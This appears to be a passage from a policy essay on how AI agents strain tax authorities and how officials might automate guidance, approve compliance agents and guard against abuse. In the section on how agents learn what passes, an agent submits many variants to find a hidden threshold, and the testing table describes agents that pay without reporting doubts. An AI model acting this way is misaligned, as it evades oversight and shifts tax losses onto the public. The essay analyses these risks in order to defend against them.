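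*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), the widest survey, found 84 services in 11 jurisdictions under strain from a surge in requests that officials or reputable outsiders attributed to AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions in German social court cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT was released.

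Schmitz and colleagues think the most exposed services are those where a successful request is worth a lot of money and where difficult paperwork has kept demand down. They name tax administration and the courts. In one of their more serious cases, Dutch property owners and the firms acting for them have already filed more objections to the valuations that municipalities use for local taxes.

Tax rulings fit this description only in part. The paperwork is difficult and the sums are large, but a firm that is seldom audited still has reasons to keep quiet even if drafting a request becomes cheaper. The IRS's fee for a ruling also stays the same however little the applicant spends on writing the request. Free channels, such as HMRC's clearances, Dutch prior consultations and explanatory notes on tax returns, are most at risk of being overwhelmed. If every agent recommended a note whenever the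 arguments were evenly balanced, officials would soon have more notes than they could read.

Tax authorities have little spare capacity to answer AI agents. The IRS already lacks the staff to answer some ruling requests or keep up with applications for pricing agreements. In Britain, two professional bodies have asked for HMRC staff to be better at resolving problems as well as easier to reach, according to ICAEW's *Agents continue to report low resolution rates when contacting HMRC* (2026). The "agents" in that title are human tax advisers.

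A modest surge in requests can cause long delays. Suppose an authority receives 2,000 requests a year and has 40 officials who can each answer 50. AI then raises the number of requests to 3,000 a year and makes each take a quarter longer to answer, so the officials can answer only 1,600. After two years they have 2,800 unanswered requests, and a new applicant waits 21 months.

### Fees, limits and forms

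Authorities can respond most quickly by making it harder to ask questions. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work in most cases, as they did in earlier surges, but warn that they deter poorer and less confident people the most. In tax, a flat fee would deter a small firm with a real doubt sooner than a multinational with a weak one. An authority could instead take a deposit and return it if the question raised a real doubt. Officials would then have to decide on each refund as well as answer the question.

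A limit on the number of requests per taxpayer avoids that problem if the authority can verify who is asking. The authority would have to count a corporate group as one taxpayer, or the group could get around the limit by asking through its subsidiaries. This limit also wouldn't restrict the length of each request. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

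Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, thinks extra staff and friction will not be enough. Most British public services judge a written claim partly by the effort that went into it, and AI has removed that effort. Loosemore would have the state work out what people are entitled to from data it already holds, then ask them to correct any mistakes. Tax returns are moving in this direction. But such a service needs rules a machine can apply, and firms request rulings where the rules are unclear. For example, the Australian commissioner could not have determined from a database of payments whether PepsiCo's bottler was paying for a brand.

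Structured forms would help officials more than long letters do. A form could require the agent to state the parties, the amounts, the contract terms and the exact legal question, with no room for 60 pages of argument. But a form collects only the facts its designer thought of, a problem American taxpayers have already met in automated guidance.

### Clear answers to unclear questions

The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant asks taxpayers a fixed series of questions online and gives an answer. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky study tools like it in their book *Automated Agencies*. They use the word "simplexity" for official explanations that present ambiguous or complicated law as clear and simple, for example by leaving out exceptions.

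*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025) discusses several of their examples. In one, a new employee of a large company uses the tool to find out whether the cost of a business degree would be deductible. One question is whether the cost relates to a job "already established" when the studies began, and the employee answers yes. The tool's response begins favourably, and only later is there a statement that employees can no longer deduct such costs. In another, a student on a swimming scholarship answers that she had to perform services for the money, because she had to stay fit and might have to help with fundraising. The tool's result is that the scholarship is taxable, which may be wrong.

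Both users had to answer a legal question that looked like an everyday one. An AI agent might do better, since it could recognise "trade or business" as a legal term and look up the cases. But it could not report a fact that none of the tool's questions covered. An applicant for a letter ruling, by contrast, has to disclose every relevant fact, so officials have a chance to notice that the case is unusual.

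Simplified guidance can also lead people to different conclusions depending on its form. Cauble surveyed people about whether a man with breathing difficulties can deduct the trip when he leaves town on his doctor's advice during wildfire smoke. The law on this is uncertain. Of the 176 people who read the IRS's written guidance, 77% thought he could not deduct it, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the tool's questions. A user who tells the tool that the trip is not mainly for medical care never sees a later question about trips taken for general health.

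Agency staff often told Blank and Osofsky that the agencies' tools were effective because the answers matched the agencies' own summaries of the law. That test would not reveal mistakes or omissions in the summaries.

### Who pays when the software is wrong?

An employee who enrols because of the tool's answer still cannot take the deduction. The IRS could collect the tax with interest and possibly a penalty, although relying on official guidance may help the employee avoid the penalty. Blank and Osofsky would let people rely more on fixed text, which the agency controls, than on answers that depend on what a user types in. Cauble replies that the Interactive Tax Assistant is closer to fixed text than it looks, because the IRS can foresee every combination of answers. The IRS could not do that with generative AI, which is one reason agencies had avoided using it for guidance.

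Italy chose a middle course in legislative decree 219 of 2023, which provides for a "simplified consultation" (*consultazione semplificata*), a free database of the tax authority's rulings, circulars and other interpretations for individuals and smaller businesses. If the database identifies a single answer to the taxpayer's question, that answer protects the taxpayer from penalties and late-payment interest, but generally not from the tax. Taxpayers may apply for a ruling only if they have consulted the database and it did not identify a single answer. The decree took effect in January 2024, before the database existed, so small taxpayers could at first still apply directly.

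This order suits AI agents, because an agent can search a database in seconds and officials would see only the questions the database could not settle. But it works only if the software correctly identifies when an answer is certain. If the software missed a conflicting ruling and returned a single answer, it would repeat the American problem and also keep the taxpayer from asking an official.

| Effect of a mistaken favourable answer | Example | Who bears the loss |
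|---|---|---|
| No protection from tax; possible relief from penalties | US Interactive Tax Assistant | The taxpayer owes the tax and interest |
| No penalties or late-payment interest | Italian simplified consultation | The taxpayer generally owes the tax |
| The authority must keep to its answer | A binding chatbot | The public loses the tax |

A binding answer is the most useful to an agent but costs the public the most, because mistakes in the taxpayer's favour are less likely to be corrected. Suppose software answers 10,000 questions a year and makes 100 mistakes in firms' favour and 100 against them, each worth €10,000 in tax. If firms' agents get 80 of the unfavourable mistakes corrected and nobody challenges the favourable ones, the authority loses €1 million and wrongly collects €200,000. Cauble doubts that taxpayers could be allowed to pay less than the law requires just because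 informal guidance was too generous.

### Software on both sides

O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI will handle much of regulatory compliance, and that this will work best if regulators automate their side too. A firm's AI could ask a regulator's AI for guidance and get a reply almost at once. They cite a proposal by John Nay and Troy Paredes for automated pre-clearance, in which the regulator's system would respond within minutes by approving an activity, asking for more information, raising concerns, or reporting that the outcome was uncertain and needed human judgement.

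An answer within minutes would help the games company, whose payment is due in ten days, but only if the system could settle whether part of the payment was a royalty. A reliable system would probably refer that question to a person. The system would therefore be most useful for sorting requests and answering the easy ones, which would save a smaller share of the work than the share of requests it handled, because easy requests take less time. If 700 of 1,000 requests are easy and take an hour each, and the other 300 take ten hours each, automating all the easy ones saves 700 of 3,700 hours, or 19%.

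O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that human regulators should never read what a firm tells the system unless it matters in a later dispute. That would remove one of the main reasons firms do not ask, the fear of attracting an audit. It would also recreate some of the secrecy of the Luxembourg rulings, since no official, at home or abroad, would know what the system had approved. A separate team could read a random sample and publish the answers without naming the firms. Firms with something to hide would again hesitate to ask, but losing their requests might do the authority little harm.

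The best argument for automation is that it could help authorities treat people more lawfully than they do now. Daly's *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* starts from the idea that people should be able to know the legal consequences of an action before they take it, and that officials should apply the law as they have stated it. Large companies buy that knowledge from advisers, while a chatbot gives some of it to everyone for free, at any hour. Around 29 tax administrations had a chatbot by 2021. A Spanish one for VAT questions cut email traffic by 90%, though that figure doesn't show how many people got the right answer.

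Daly accepts that chatbots make mistakes and handle complicated cases poorly. He thinks taxpayers should still be able to rely on the chatbots' answers, either under the doctrine of legitimate expectations or a statute that binds the tax authority.

He also argues that AI could give fuller reasons than officials do. For example, a letter opening a fraud investigation could list the factors the system considered and the weight it gave each. Such explanations are reconstructed after the decision and may not match what happened inside the model. Daly replies that courts have the same difficulty with human officials, whose stated reasons may hide their real ones. Even an imperfect explanation would be more useful than Marius Kohl's stamp, because a court or another government could check it against the law.

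In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) worries that more capable agencies will produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions, unless someone holds them accountable for results. A tax authority could check for this by giving its system the same facts twice, once with a famous company's name and once with an invented one. If the answers differed, the written reasons would not be the real basis for the decision.

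### Approving the agent instead of each case

Authorities could also avoid most questions by examining how a firm's agent deals with tax, much as they examine a firm's tax control framework in cooperative compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier propose something similar for regulation in general. Firms that properly use an approved compliance system might get fewer inspections, or a court might presume that they had complied unless the regulator proved otherwise. A firm that gave the system misleading information would lose this protection. O'Keefe and Frazier would also want several approved suppliers of these systems, so that none could charge too much.

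For tax, starting with fewer inspections is safer than starting with a legal presumption in the firm's favour. An authority that inspects a firm less often can increase inspections again the next year, while a legal presumption would also protect mistakes that the approval process had missed.

| What officials would test | How | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases the agent escalates | Put invented doubtful transactions into a copy of the firm's system | It pays without reporting the doubt |
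| How it records facts | Compare its account with the contracts and emails | It leaves out a related deal |
| What it decides alone | Check a sample of real transactions | It treats similar payments differently |
| What the firm told it to do | Read its instructions on tax and risk | They discourage it from raising doubts |

The last test has no good equivalent for human staff. The Dutch authority has to interview directors about their attitude to tax, but an agent's instructions are in writing. A firm could still encourage the same behaviour in other ways, such as choosing the agent that interrupts least.

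The test of how the agent records facts depends on which records officials are allowed to see. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) reports that proposed changes to HMRC's powers could cover AI-generated tax calculations and related records, but the draft does not explicitly give HMRC access to whole chatbot conversations. An approval scheme would therefore need its own agreement on which records the firm keeps and shows to officials.

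Testing whether an agent escalates doubtful transactions can take only 59 invented cases. If the agent catches them all, it probably misses fewer than one in twenty such transactions, by the same arithmetic as the bakery group's invoice sample. This holds only if the invented cases resemble real ones and the agent does not recognise them as a test.

An AI agent is no longer comparable to a firm's controls when the supplier updates the model. A tax department changes gradually, and most of the staff who passed last year's test still work there, but a new model can handle every type of transaction differently from one day to the next. If the supplier updated the model monthly and officials wrote 59 new cases each time, they would need 708 cases a year. At half a day per case, officials would spend 354 days a year on one agent.

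Officials could save time by running the old and new versions of an agent on the same past transactions and reading only those where the answers differed. If the versions disagreed on 80 out of 10,000 payments, a person could check the 80 in a few days. This would catch new mistakes but not those that both versions shared. Until the check was complete, the firm could keep using the approved version, though it would lack improvements and new tax rules.

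Another difference is that thousands of firms may use the same agent. Approval then takes less work, because the authority can test the model once at the supplier and check only how each firm has set it up. The Dutch authority already supervises small businesses in a similar way, through their advisers. But a weakness in an approved agent could affect a large part of the economy, not just one adviser's clients, while the authority was auditing those firms less than before.

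Approving an agent also doesn't resolve the cases it escalates. An agent that passes every test will escalate more cases than a careless one, and a person at the firm or the authority still has to deal with them.

### How agents could learn what passes

Human applicants submit few versions of a plan, because each one costs money and the IRS will not rule on alternatives. An agent could submit hundreds of variants to an automated service. Suppose the service treats an instrument as debt if at least a certain share of its return is fixed interest, but does not reveal the share. The agent asks about 50%, then 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. After ten questions, it has located the threshold to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

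An agent that questions an authority's software to find a threshold does little harm if the threshold is set by law, since taxpayers are entitled to know it and the authority could publish it. The harm arises when the agent finds a gap that exists only in the software and the firm designs its transaction to fit. Blank and Osofsky want agencies to publish the full decision trees behind their tools. That would help honest users and critics see omissions, but an agent could then search for gaps without asking any questions.

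The authority could limit the number of questions about each transaction, require a named officer to confirm that the firm really plans it, and look for groups of nearly identical requests. These measures would also burden honest firms, which often change their plans during negotiations. An adviser with 500 clients could spread the questions among them, so the authority would have to compare requests across firms. A better approach would be to make software's answers provisional when the facts lie close to a boundary, and have an official confirm them. Firms near the boundary would have to wait for a final answer, but they are also the most likely to have designed their transactions around it.

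### Drafts that officials sign

Tax advisers in Luxembourg wrote the rulings that Kohl stamped, and the IRS sometimes asks applicants to draft theirs. AI will make such drafts more polished and harder to fault. An official with many to read in little time may approve a well-written draft that omits the strongest opposing argument.

The authority could have its own AI system write the case against each draft before an official reads it. This resembles the Swedish procedure, in which the Tax Agency argues against the applicant before the council. It would cost little, but it would fail if both sides' models missed the same problems, so the authority should use a model from a different supplier than the applicant's. It would be more reliable to have the official write the main reasons without copying the draft, and have a colleague who has not dealt with the applicant approve them. That would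 use up much of the time the draft saved, so an authority might reserve it for large or novel cases.

### Shopping between countries

A firm looking for a lenient country once needed advisers who knew the different countries. If many countries automated their services, an agent could put the same question to all of them in an afternoon and recommend the answer that would cost the firm least. Countries that wanted the business could set their software to give generous answers, without relying on an obliging official.

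Existing safeguards, such as exchanging summaries of rulings and requiring real business activity, would still apply. But officials have seldom followed up the summaries they receive, and automated answers could produce many more. AI could compare each summary with the taxpayer's return and alert an official to differences, though officials would then spend time on false alarms.

A simpler rule would bar software from giving binding answers on transfer prices or cross-border financing. Firms would have to take those questions to officials, preferably in both countries. The drawback is considerable, because these are the questions on which multinationals most want certainty, and agreements between countries already take years.

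### One mistake, thousands of firms

A mistaken letter ruling usually benefits one taxpayer. If the mistake costs €4,000 in tax a year, the public can afford it. But if an automated service gives the same answer to 5,000 firms, or a widely used agent copies it from one client's case to the rest, the loss is €20 million a year.

Authorities could let only the firm that asked rely on the answer, as the IRS does with its letter rulings and Italy with its database. That would stop agents from copying an answer without asking, but the service could still repeat a wrong answer to each firm that asks. Each automated answer should therefore expire after a year or two, and the authority should be able to correct it for future transactions at any time. Firms would get less certainty for long projects, so they would still need an official's ruling for a factory or a twenty-year loan. Once officials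 notice a mistake in the software, they can correct it for everyone in a day, whereas the Dutch government had to go back through thousands of rulings to find the improper ones.

Officials would find it hard to notice wrong answers that favour firms, because firms do not complain about them. They would have to check a regular sample of favourable answers, and follow complaints about unfavourable ones to see whether many had the same cause. Authorities may not do either. *HMRC 'flying blind' on over 1.2m tax demands* (Grice, 2026) reports that HMRC admitted it does not track how many of those demands people challenge.
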